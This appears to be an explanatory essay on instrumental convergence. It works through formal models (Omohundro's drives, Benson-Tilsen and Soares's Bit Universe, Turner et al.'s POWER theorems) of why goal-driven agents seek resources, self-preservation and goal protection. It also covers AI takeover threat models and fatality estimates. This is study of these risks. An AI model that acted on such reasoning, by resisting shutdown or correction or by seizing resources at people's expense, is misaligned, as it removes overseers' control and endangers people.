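# Rival resource-maximising agents: which utility functions lead to power-seeking, conflict or cooperation

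## Goals, resources and rivals

An agent that wants only paperclips and an agent that wants only staples are indifferent to each other's products. But both need steel, energy and factory space, and steel used for staples is unavailable for paperclips. Economists, game theorists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have studied how much such agents gather, what they risk for it, and whether they fight, ignore each other or reach an agreement. The outcomes depend a good deal on exactly what each agent wants.

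In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. It could be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Saying that a program "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses actions it expects to serve the goal of having paperclips, and doesn't imply that it has feelings. An agent's final goals are what it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help achieve the final ones. For a program whose final goal is to make paperclips, getting steel is an instrumental goal. Resources are things that serve many goals, such as matter, energy, money or computing power. A rival is another agent that needs the same resources for a different goal.

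### Expected utility

The theory represents an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the paperclip maker has one delivery of wire and two machines. The old machine turns the wire into 60 paperclips without fail. The new one makes 150 half the time, and the other half it jams and ruins the wire. If utility is simply the number of paperclips, the old machine is worth 60 and the new one is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 0 = 75. The agent runs the new machine, even though it will end up with nothing half the time. (The usual definition adds durability: in LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a forum where much of this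 theory grew up, utility is the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts.)

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gave the standard argument from economics that a capable agent would act as if it maximises expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up any better off, and other agents can exploit them. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and under the theorem Omohundro relied on, an agent without them acts as if it maximises expected utility.

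The argument is weaker than it looks. Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent which never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by holding a few incoherent beliefs, and may save effort. Tarsney is also sceptical in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but adopts expected utility as the field's standard account of instrumental rationality. Expected utility theory still leaves an agent's goals open, since any ranking of outcomes will fit it.

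### Why most goals favour gathering resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that we can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goals, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The running example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games.

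The chess robot's first subgoal is survival, because it can't win games once someone unplugs it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this step, while adult audiences fought it furiously. The robot has a similar reason to protect its goal. If an engineer made it care about checkers as well, it would play less chess, and it judges that change by its current goal. It also has a reason to improve itself, because a better search algorithm takes resources to develop only once and helps in every later game.

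The robot also needs resources such as computing power, and money to buy chess books and tutors. It does better to get these resources early, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from using them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might take resources that others already hold. A pure chess goal gives the robot no reason to avoid the later methods on that list, and no reason to prefer them to trade unless they yield more chess.

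Each of these drives has exceptions, several of which involve other agents. Omohundro allowed that a defeated system might accept a partial rewrite of its goals to avoid destruction. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* notes that if two AIs share the same goal, the weaker might do best to destroy itself and let the stronger pursue it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2023) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI threatens its unimproved original in much the way that a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. The strength of that reason depends on what the original values. An AI that cares about chess loses little by being replaced if the improved version reliably cares about chess too.

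Bostrom put the case more generally, in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent agent could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, so we can't infer from its intelligence that it will be kind or modest in what it wants. There are small exceptions, since a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these goals overlaps heavily with Omohundro's and consists of survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. But Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can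 have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filling out a tax return, without any urge to do it.

Bostrom thought it entirely unwarranted to assume that an agent with no one to impress would stop gathering resources at some comfortable level. Once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, it needs only one successful probe to get a large part of the universe, so even resources of slight value are worth collecting. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers to work out how best to arrange the planet.

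According to *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, an agent will use all the energy it can reach if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Agents that maximise paperclips or diamonds meet this condition because they can use more energy to make more of them. So does an agent that wants a button to stay pressed for as long as possible, since it can always add another wall to the fortress around the button. Others have since tried to prove versions of the claim in formal models.

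### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first, that resources would help with a great many goals, is hard to deny. The second is that agents will therefore pursue resources, and it is a much stronger claim still that they will do so far enough to disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which can help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

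This seems right about agents with many goals, but it has much less force against the paperclip maker, which by stipulation has one goal and no scruples to weigh against it. Even the paperclip maker, though, won't necessarily choose an action just because it is useful. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but it is a poor choice when someone else sells the same trip for $400. Similarly, seizing a rival's steel has to yield more paperclips than buying the steel or finding some elsewhere, not just more than sitting still.

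Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. There is some truth in the idea that power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, is useful for most goals. But an observer who knows nothing of an agent's goals often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power, and so cannot use the thesis to predict what it will do. The thesis is most predictive for an agent with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, and two evenly matched rivals are far from having that. Bostrom similarly cautioned that a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and that the presence of other powerful agents raises strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend". We can therefore predict rather little about rivals from the general argument, and need to look at the details of their goals.

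### What the goal is about

A utility function can assign value to products, resources, or the general ability to achieve things. Agents of all three kinds may look alike while a resource such as steel is plentiful and they are all gathering it.

The paperclip maker values paperclips, and values steel only as material for making them, so it eventually uses the steel up. Arbital stresses that the agent doesn't need a separate liking for steel to acquire it, just as a traveller doesn't need to enjoy buying tickets to buy one for a flight. A separate liking would interfere with the agent's goal by giving it a reason to keep steel instead of making paperclips.

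An agent that values steel for its own sake treats every paperclip it makes as a loss, because making one uses up steel. An agent that values general ability also values steel, along with knowledge, allies and access, and losing an option lowers its utility even if it would never have used that option. General ability has several formal definitions, which do not always agree.

Agents can come to value a means to a goal for its own sake. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the opened chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that broadly trained systems would make such a crude mistake. But something similar has happened in humans, because natural selection left them with a curiosity that needs no further purpose. A pure paperclip maker, by contrast, would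 learn a fact only if it expected the fact to help it make more paperclips.

### The shape of the curve

The other important feature of a goal is how utility rises with quantity, which can be shown on a graph with units on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis.

For some agents, utility rises in a straight line with resources, so the thousandth unit adds as much as the first. Such an agent is risk-neutral in resources and values a half chance of 100 units the same as a certain 50. For others, the curve rises steeply at first and then more slowly, but never becomes flat. Each further unit is worth less than the last, which makes the agent risk-averse in resources, so it will accept a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty. A capped curve rises to a ceiling and stays there. An all-or-nothing curve is flat except for a jump at some threshold. Some agents care how they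 stand relative to a rival, and a single curve can't describe their utility because the curve shifts as the rival gains or loses resources.

The two paperclip machines show what these shapes do to a choice. Suppose that a rival already has 40 staples.

| Shape | Utility | Old machine (60 for sure) | New machine (150 or nothing) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Number of paperclips | 60 | 75 | New |
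| Levelling off | Square root of the number | 7.7 | 6.1 | Old |
| Capped | The number, up to 32 | 32 | 16 | Old |
| All-or-nothing | 1 for at least 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | New |
| Relative to a rival | Own paperclips minus the rival's staples | 20 | 35 | New |

The figures can be compared only within a row, since each agent has its own scale. The all-or-nothing agent gambles because 60 paperclips are worthless to it; with a threshold of 50, it would take the old machine. The agent that compares itself with its rival picks the same machine as the straight-line agent, but it would give up almost one paperclip to destroy one staple, where the ordinary paperclip maker would give up nothing. Its choice of machine also depends on how it makes the comparison. If it wants the largest possible share of all paperclips and staples, it chooses the old machine, which gives it 0.60, over the new one,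 which gives it 0.39.

Limiting how much an agent is meant to produce does not necessarily limit the resources it will seek. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can spend more resources on checking that there are 32, and then on checking the check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it has no reason to stop. Arbital suggests that to get an agent that does stop, designers would have to give it a task that a bounded effort can complete and penalise its impact on everything else.

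### The test contest

When two resource-maximising agents meet, one may suppress the other or they may compromise, depending on what they want and what they would lose by fighting. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay on AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which an AI prevents other projects from building powerful AIs at all, to avoid competition. Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for the whole prize. A small numerical contest, with the losses from fighting held fixed, shows how the outcome depends on the agents' goals.

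Two agents face 100 units of a resource that both can use. They can fight over it or divide it by agreement. Each side has a 0.5 probability of winning a fight. Fighting destroys 20 units, the winner gets the remaining 80, and the loser gets nothing. In a deal, one side gets *s* units for sure and the other gets 100 − *s*. Both sides know all this, and in the basic version deals are binding.

An agent's least acceptable share is the smallest sure share that it likes as much as fighting. If *u* is its utility function, that is the smallest *s* for which

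*u*(*s*) = 0.5 × *u*(80) + 0.5 × *u*(0).

The equation needs a small adjustment for two kinds of agent. If an agent's utility jumps at a threshold, there may be no share exactly as good as fighting, so its least acceptable share is the smallest one it likes at least as well as fighting. If an agent cares about its rival's holdings, *u* must depend on both its own holdings and its rival's, which are *s* and 100 − *s* after a deal, and either 80 and 0 or 0 and 80 after a fight.

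The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both agents prefer to fighting. When each agent always prefers a larger share, the first prefers a deal if its share, *s*, is more than some minimum *a*, and the second prefers a deal if its share, 100 − *s*, is more than some minimum *b*. The range for *s* therefore runs from *a* to 100 − *b*, and a deal is possible only if *a* + *b* is less than 100.

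For any objective, three questions about the agent then remain. The first is how much it wants, and whether its utility is still rising at 80 units or levelled off long before. The second is how much it will risk, and whether it would accept less than it would get on average from fighting or hold out for more. The third is whether it fights, tolerates or bargains with a rival, and whether it cares how much the rival gets.

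## An agent that does not care what happens in its neighbour's region

Suppose the staple maker can neither fight nor bargain, and only occupies ground that contains useful steel. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled mathematically what a neighbour like the paperclip maker would then do. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They conceded that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions his conclusion needs, and some of them fail when the staple maker is a real opponent.

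### Regions, actions and resources

The universe in this model consists of *n* regions, and each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ. At every time step the agent chooses one action for each region. Each region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

Many actions require resources. The agent has a pool of them and at each step allocates parts of the pool to different regions, which determines what it can do in each. One action, halting, requires no resources and is always available. Each region *i* then returns a set of resources *G*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*), which depends on the agent's allocation *R*, its action *a* and the region's state *s*, and may be larger or smaller than *R*. The agent's next pool is what it held in reserve plus what the regions return. A technology also counts as a resource if having it makes new actions possible.

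The agent's utility adds up over regions:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent's utility depends only on the final state. A strategy lists every action and allocation from start to finish, and it is feasible if the agent will have the resources for each step when it reaches that step. The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest utility. It knows what every action will do, so it faces no risk and makes no mistakes.

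An agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value in every state. The paperclip maker is indifferent to the staple maker's region, so its only possible motive for acting there is to get something it can use elsewhere.

### Free and cheap lunches

A null action returns only resources that were already in *R*, so *G*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊆ *R*. An agent can still change a region a great deal using only null actions, because repainting the neighbour's factory is null, just as halting is.

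A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it used (*G*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊇ *R*) and at least one action is non-null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no initial resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the rest of the universe if it borrows only resources that the strategy does not use in other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because they take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return what it used, and building the panels doesn't. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes agents as extracting resources whenever those resources are more useful than the ones spent extracting them. That is true of any maximiser, but the theorems cover only seizures that meet the stricter definition.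 They don't cover a war, which burns fuel and ammunition long before it gains any resources.

### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region *i* and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region. The proof starts with an optimal strategy *B* that extracts nothing from region *i* and replaces its actions there with the lunch *C*. The lunch returns all the resources it uses, so the agent can still carry out the rest of *B*. The agent doesn't care how region *i* ends up, so *U*(*B* with *C*) = *U*(*B*), and the new strategy is also optimal. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the neighbour's resources alone, though it may also gain nothing by taking them.

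Theorem 2 supplies the reason. Let *v*₀ be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *v*₁ be what it gets from them by following some plan that runs on the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

*v*₁ > *v*₀,

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. The proof compares two totals. Region *i* contributes the same constant *c* whatever happens to it, so eating the lunch yields *v*₁ + *c*, while a strategy that extracts nothing yields at most *v*₀ + *c*.

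Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst that region *i* could be in the agent's eyes, that is, the maximum of *U*ᵢ minus its minimum. If

*v*₁ > *v*₀ + Δ,

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*. Even if the lunch leaves the region in its worst state, the agent gets at least *v*₁ + min *U*ᵢ. If it extracts nothing and the region ends up in its best state, it gets at most *v*₀ + max *U*ᵢ, which is less.

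Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems guarantee at least one action that brings something out of the region, and a single shovelful of ore would be enough to satisfy them. This is weaker than their summary of the argument, that rational agents "tend to seize all available resources". The theorems would imply that an agent takes all the ore only if it also had a use for every unit.

### The Bit Universe

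In the paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, the agent has such a use. Each region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy in a region to flip a bit there between 0 and 1. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with one weight for each region.

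Suppose the neighbour's region holds 1010 and has weight 0, the agent's own region holds 0000 and has weight 1, and the agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves its neighbour alone, it has to burn its own bits for energy. Burning two of them gives it enough energy to flip the other two, and the region ends as XX11, for a utility of 2. It can't do better, because burning one bit gives enough energy for only one flip, and burning three leaves only one bit to flip.

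If it burns the neighbour's four bits instead, it gets four units of energy and flips all four of its own. The regions end as XXXX and 1111, and its utility is 4. This takes five steps, since each flip comes one step after the burn that powers it. Theorem 2 applies because *v*₀ = 2 and *v*₁ = 4. The theorem implies only that the agent burns some of the neighbour's bits, but here it burns all four, because burning two or three gives a utility of only 3, and burning one leaves it at 2.

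An agent typically burns nearly all the bits in a region it does not care about. Suppose that each region has *m* bits, that the agent cares about every region except its neighbour's, and that the regions it cares about contain at least *m* 0s. Then every optimal strategy burns all of the neighbour's bits, or all but one. If two were left and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one of the two to flip that 0. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit it cared about to make all the flips. It would have done better to burn one of the neighbour's two bits instead and, if necessary, burn the other to turn the saved bit into a 1.

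### How much it would have to care

Now suppose the agent gives weight *w* to each 1 in the neighbour's region. The region can hold between zero and four 1s, so Δ = 4*w*. Theorem 3 then guarantees some extraction if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, that is, if *w* is below 0.5.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, though, and the agent doesn't actually hold back at 0.5. Working through all the possible final states gives these optimal outcomes:

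| Weight on each of the neighbour's 1s | Neighbour's region, at first 1010 | Agent's region, at first 0000 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1X1X | X111 | 3 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 1111 | XXX1 | 1 + 4*w* |

Burning the neighbour's two 0s, which the agent does not value, yields 3 + 2*w*, so at every weight it is better than leaving the region untouched, which yields 2 + 2*w*. Theorem 3 does not capture this because it assumes the worst conceivable loss, 4*w*. The agent would lose only 2*w* by burning everything, and nothing by burning the 0s.

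Above a weight of 1, the agent stops extracting and spends its own energy on improving the neighbour's region by its own standards. If the neighbour needed the pattern 1010, perhaps because it was a record of something, the neighbour has lost that pattern in every row of the table. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached the same conclusion, that an agent either strips a region it doesn't care about or reshapes a region it does care about.

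A thing survives in this universe if it is already the way the agent wants it, and being in a favoured region isn't enough. Suppose three regions hold one bit each, 1, 0 and 0, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The agent wants to flip the 0 in the third region and must burn another bit to do it. It burns the 0 in the second region and spares the 1 in the first, although it cares more about the second region. This leaves it with a utility of 1 + 3 = 4, whereas burning the 1 would leave it with 3.

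### Why plenty elsewhere does not protect a neighbour

An obvious reply is that a powerful agent wouldn't bother with one small inhabited patch when the universe is so large. In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), the physicist Frank Tipler predicted that AIs will leave the Earth and "never look back", since they will have the entire universe to expand into.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that the agent might well find more energy in the asteroid belt, but will take the Earth's as well unless taking it uses more energy than it yields. By their figures, each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, so stripping that matter yields about ten days' worth of sunlight at once. Soares repeated the argument in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* and added that an agent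 that enclosed the sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth without touching it.

In the Bit Universe, abundant resources protect the neighbour only if the agent's wants can be fully met. With a third, uninhabited region of weight 0 and four bits to burn, the agent could reach 1111 at home without the neighbour's help, so *v*₀ would rise to 4 and Theorem 2 would no longer apply. Even then, the agent would have no reason to burn the empty region's bits rather than the neighbour's. If it had more 0s at home than the empty region's bits could turn into 1s, it would burn bits in both regions. The paperclip maker always has a reason to use both regions, because it can use any amount of steel.

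The argument is much weaker if the agent cares even slightly about what happens there. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could get perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans, so even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it killed them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Soares replied that his post was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and that making an AI care even a tiny bit in the right way is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

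Whether an agent that cares slightly about its neighbour leaves it alone depends on the form the caring takes. Suppose the agent has 250,000 regions like its own, containing a million 0s in total. It can reach a utility of 500,000 by itself, or 500,002 by using the neighbour's four bits. If it places a fixed value of more than 2 units on the neighbour's region staying exactly as it is, it leaves the region alone, and 2 units is only one part in 250,000 of its total. Christiano's point holds for this agent, since the more resources it has, the smaller the share of its utility needed to protect the neighbour. But if it instead gives a weight to each of the neighbour's 1s, it burns all four bits at any weight below 0.5, just as it did when it had only one region, because it still gains more at home than it loses next door. Likewise, an agent that gives people a thousandth of the weight it gives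 paperclips would turn them into paperclips however many galaxies it owned.

Lump-like concerns seem fairly common in humans, who will pay to preserve a particular forest or building. It is unclear whether AIs would have such concerns, and an AI that did might still care about something other than what its neighbour wants. Redwood Research notes that an AI with a faint wish to keep people alive might put them in a shelter and boil the oceans.

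The neighbour is worse off when the agent has other rivals. Christiano thought humanity was most likely to die because powerful AI systems were in conflict with each other. Growing a few days faster hardly matters to an agent with the universe to itself, but in a race it can mean a much larger share of everything. Redwood Research includes an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate among the cases where an AI caring slightly about humans would not be enough to keep them alive. It guesses overall that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that outcome is far more likely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they still expect AI to consume the Earth for resources.

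### Trade, seizure and neighbours who respond

Some writers had argued that trade is a convergent instrumental goal. Mark Waser thought that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation pays, and J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AIs to behave well to reap the gains from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agreed. The agent in their model trades with a neighbour only as long as trade gives it more than it could get by force or other means. They thought Waser's assumption was reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than all of humanity, but not for one that could rearrange the Earth without anyone being able to stop it.

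The Bit Universe has no trade in it, but it's easy to add some. Suppose the neighbour can deliver two units of energy from elsewhere in return for being left alone. With two units the agent reaches a utility of 3, and by seizing all four bits it reaches 4, so it refuses. If the neighbour can spoil three of its bits before the agent gets to them, seizure yields one unit of energy and a utility of 2, and the agent accepts. (Bits never grow back, so the agent loses no future income by burning them. A neighbour that keeps producing may be worth sparing for that reason.)

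Within the model's rules, a neighbour can do little more than spoil the bits in its own region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model handles other agents only if the main agent can predict what its actions will do in each region, inhabited or not. A rival is therefore a predictable part of the environment. It can destroy what the agent sends into its region, but it can't retaliate against the agent's home, because what happens in each region depends only on that region's state and what the agent does there. Nor can it make a threat whose outcome the agent is unsure of.

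In the test contest, an agent that is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting has a least acceptable share of all 100 units, so there is nothing to negotiate. If the fight would destroy 20 units, its least acceptable share drops to 80, and the neighbour could keep up to 20 by handing over the rest. So even a neighbour that is certain to lose can bargain if the attacker would lose resources by conquering it.

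### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, concluded that results like these don't support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. We already knew that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly. Theorem 3 also covers agents that care somewhat about people, but moving resources from one place to another is ordinary and often right. Thorstad's objection, called premise shifting, is that the paper containing the theorem argues about trade-offs in general and never establishes the alarming claim that almost any superintelligent agent will face a trade-off that disempowers humanity, and will take it.

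The theorems don't establish the alarming claim either, since Theorem 3 doesn't determine how large Δ will be. This gap matters little when we apply the model to rivals with unrelated goals, because we can assume without argument that a paperclip maker is indifferent to staples.

Thorstad also objected that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight so that resources flow into it. In the table, a large weight stops the extraction, but the region still ends as 1111, which suits a neighbour who wants 1s but not one who needs 1010. The disagreement is partly due to different rules. In Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe, the agent can burn only 1s, and utility adds up over time as well as over regions. Under those rules, a weight above 1 leaves 1010 untouched because the agent has no worthless bits to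 burn for energy. Under the original rules, the designers also have to get the agent to value the right thing, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed this would be hard because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support that assumption.

The next objection is that the danger may be easy to fix. Thorstad suggests making the agent averse to risk, capping its utility, giving priority to worse-off regions, or forbidding certain acts outright. These do quite different things in the worked example:

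- Risk aversion changes nothing, because burning the neighbour's bits involves no risk.
- A cap at a utility of 2 removes the agent's reason to burn them but gives it no reason not to, which is the situation in Theorem 1.
- Priority for the worse off, with each region's value set to the square root of its number of 1s, stops the agent from stripping the neighbour. Burning everything scores 2.00 and leaving 1010 alone scores 2.83. But burning only the 0s scores 3.15, so the agent still interferes.
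- A flat ban on touching the neighbour's region works, if the agent obeys it.

Thorstad also proposes multiplying the utility of each act by γ, the probability that humans would judge it not to be morally catastrophic. Suppose γ is the same for any burning of the neighbour's bits, and is 1 for leaving them alone. The agent then compares 4γ with 2 and leaves the bits alone when γ is below 0.5. If utility is multiplied by γ² instead, it leaves them alone when γ is below about 0.71. This would work too, if the agent estimates γ honestly. But it makes the neighbour's fate matter to the agent, which is one of the two remedies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves recommended. The other was not to build powerful maximisers at all. The two sides disagree about how hard such a fix would be to install, and the model provides no evidence about that.

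Finally, Thorstad finds it odd that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would be too simple, or too amoral, to respond to the reasons against doing so. The standard answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent can fully understand a moral reason and give it no weight. That shows such an agent is possible, but Thorstad wants an argument that it is likely. A model that starts by stipulating the agent's utility function can't provide that argument.

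## An agent whose goal is unknown

We needed to know the paperclip maker's utility function to work out what it would do in its neighbour's region. If the staple maker meets an agent whose goal it doesn't know, it can still make a prediction by treating that agent's utility function as chosen at random and working out what share of possible goals would favour each action.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Some researchers had expected intelligent machines to seek power, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues argued that the tendency comes from the structure of an agent's environment and doesn't require human-like instincts.

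### A world with one dead end

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what it does. The agent is in one of finitely many states, and its next state depends only on its current state and the action it takes. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest total discounted reward.

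In a simple example, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it enters a state called Off and stays there forever, as if someone had shut it down. If it goes right, it reaches a hub, then moves to A, B or C and stays there forever.

A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in any of the 24 possible orders. In 6 of these orders Off has the highest reward and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of these goals, even though none of them rewards staying switched on for its own sake.

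An impatient agent is harder to predict, because going right means spending a step at the hub first. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Going right is better when

*R*(Off) < (1 − γ) × *R*(hub) + γ × max(*R*(A), *R*(B), *R*(C)).

The chance that such a random number falls below some value between 0 and 1 is that value itself, so the probability of going right is the average of the right-hand side. The hub's reward averages 1/2, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The probability is therefore

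(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

It rises from 0.5 for an agent that looks only one step ahead to 0.75 for a perfectly patient one.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understood power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state on average over many goals. Let *V*(*s*, γ) be the most that an agent with reward function *R* can get from state *s* onwards. Then

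POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't control. The factor in front scales the total down to the size of a single step's reward. Otherwise, the total would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

An agent in Off collects *R*(Off) at every step, so *V* is *R*(Off)/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to the average of *R*(Off), which is 0.5. At the hub it reduces to the average of the largest reward among A, B and C, which is 0.75. Going right counts as seeking POWER because it leads to a state with more of it.

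These figures depend on how we pick the goals. If we were sure the agent wanted only to be in Off, Off would have as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues counted permutations to find a sense in which Off has less POWER whatever we believe about the agent's goals.

### The symmetry argument

A perfectly patient agent strictly prefers going left only if Off has the highest reward. If we swap the rewards of Off and A, A has the highest reward and the agent goes right. Swapping again restores the original goal, so two different left-favouring goals can't turn into the same right-favouring one. Among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many therefore favour right as favour left. In this graph we could also swap Off's reward with B's or C's, so each left-favouring goal corresponds to three right-favouring ones.

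The argument does not depend on the rewards being 3, 2, 1 and 0. Whatever the four rewards are, the agent never prefers left in more arrangements than it prefers right. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the agent is indifferent in three of the four arrangements. In the fourth, Off has the 0, so the agent goes right.

This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" goals favour an action. Their theorem for perfectly patient agents covers any choice between two sets of final destinations. A destination can be an end state or a loop that the agent repeats for ever. If the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining destinations, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the first set as favour the second. A version for impatient agents also requires a copy of the whole journey, and the graph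 with the hub doesn't have one.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one "game over" screen. A living player can reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's own scoring.

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which the action leading to more POWER (0.75 against 0.67) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals. This can happen if one road leads straight to a junction with two end states, while another leads to an inn where the agent can either stay for ever or walk on to the same junction. The inn gives the agent more POWER because it leaves three destinations open instead of two. But two thirds of goals rank one of the junction's end states above the inn, and a patient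 agent with such a goal has no reason to stop at the inn on the way.

The definition also counts anything an agent could do under some policy, including picking the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues suggested a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows. Later, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They found that the tendency appears in many decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them from one outcome to another. So the objection that real systems are never optimal doesn't by itself refute the result.

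### Goals about the agent's own actions

The counts change a great deal with what the goals are about. Suppose that after going left or right, the agent presses one of three buttons at each of ten steps. If it went right, each press shows it A, B or C. If it went left, the buttons are dead and it sees Off every time. (The model lets a switched-off agent go on pressing dead buttons.)

| What the goal ranks | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | Share of strict rankings that favour right |
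|---|---|---|---|
| The last thing the agent sees | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 59,049 | Over 99.99% |
| Everything the agent sees and does | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to press the buttons. On the right, each produces a different sequence of sights. On the left, they all produce the same sequence, so they count as one outcome unless the goal also distinguishes between the presses. If it does, we can pair every history on the left with one on the right. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns every goal that favours the left into one that favours the right, and vice versa, so the two kinds of goal are equally common and the tendency to favour the right disappears.

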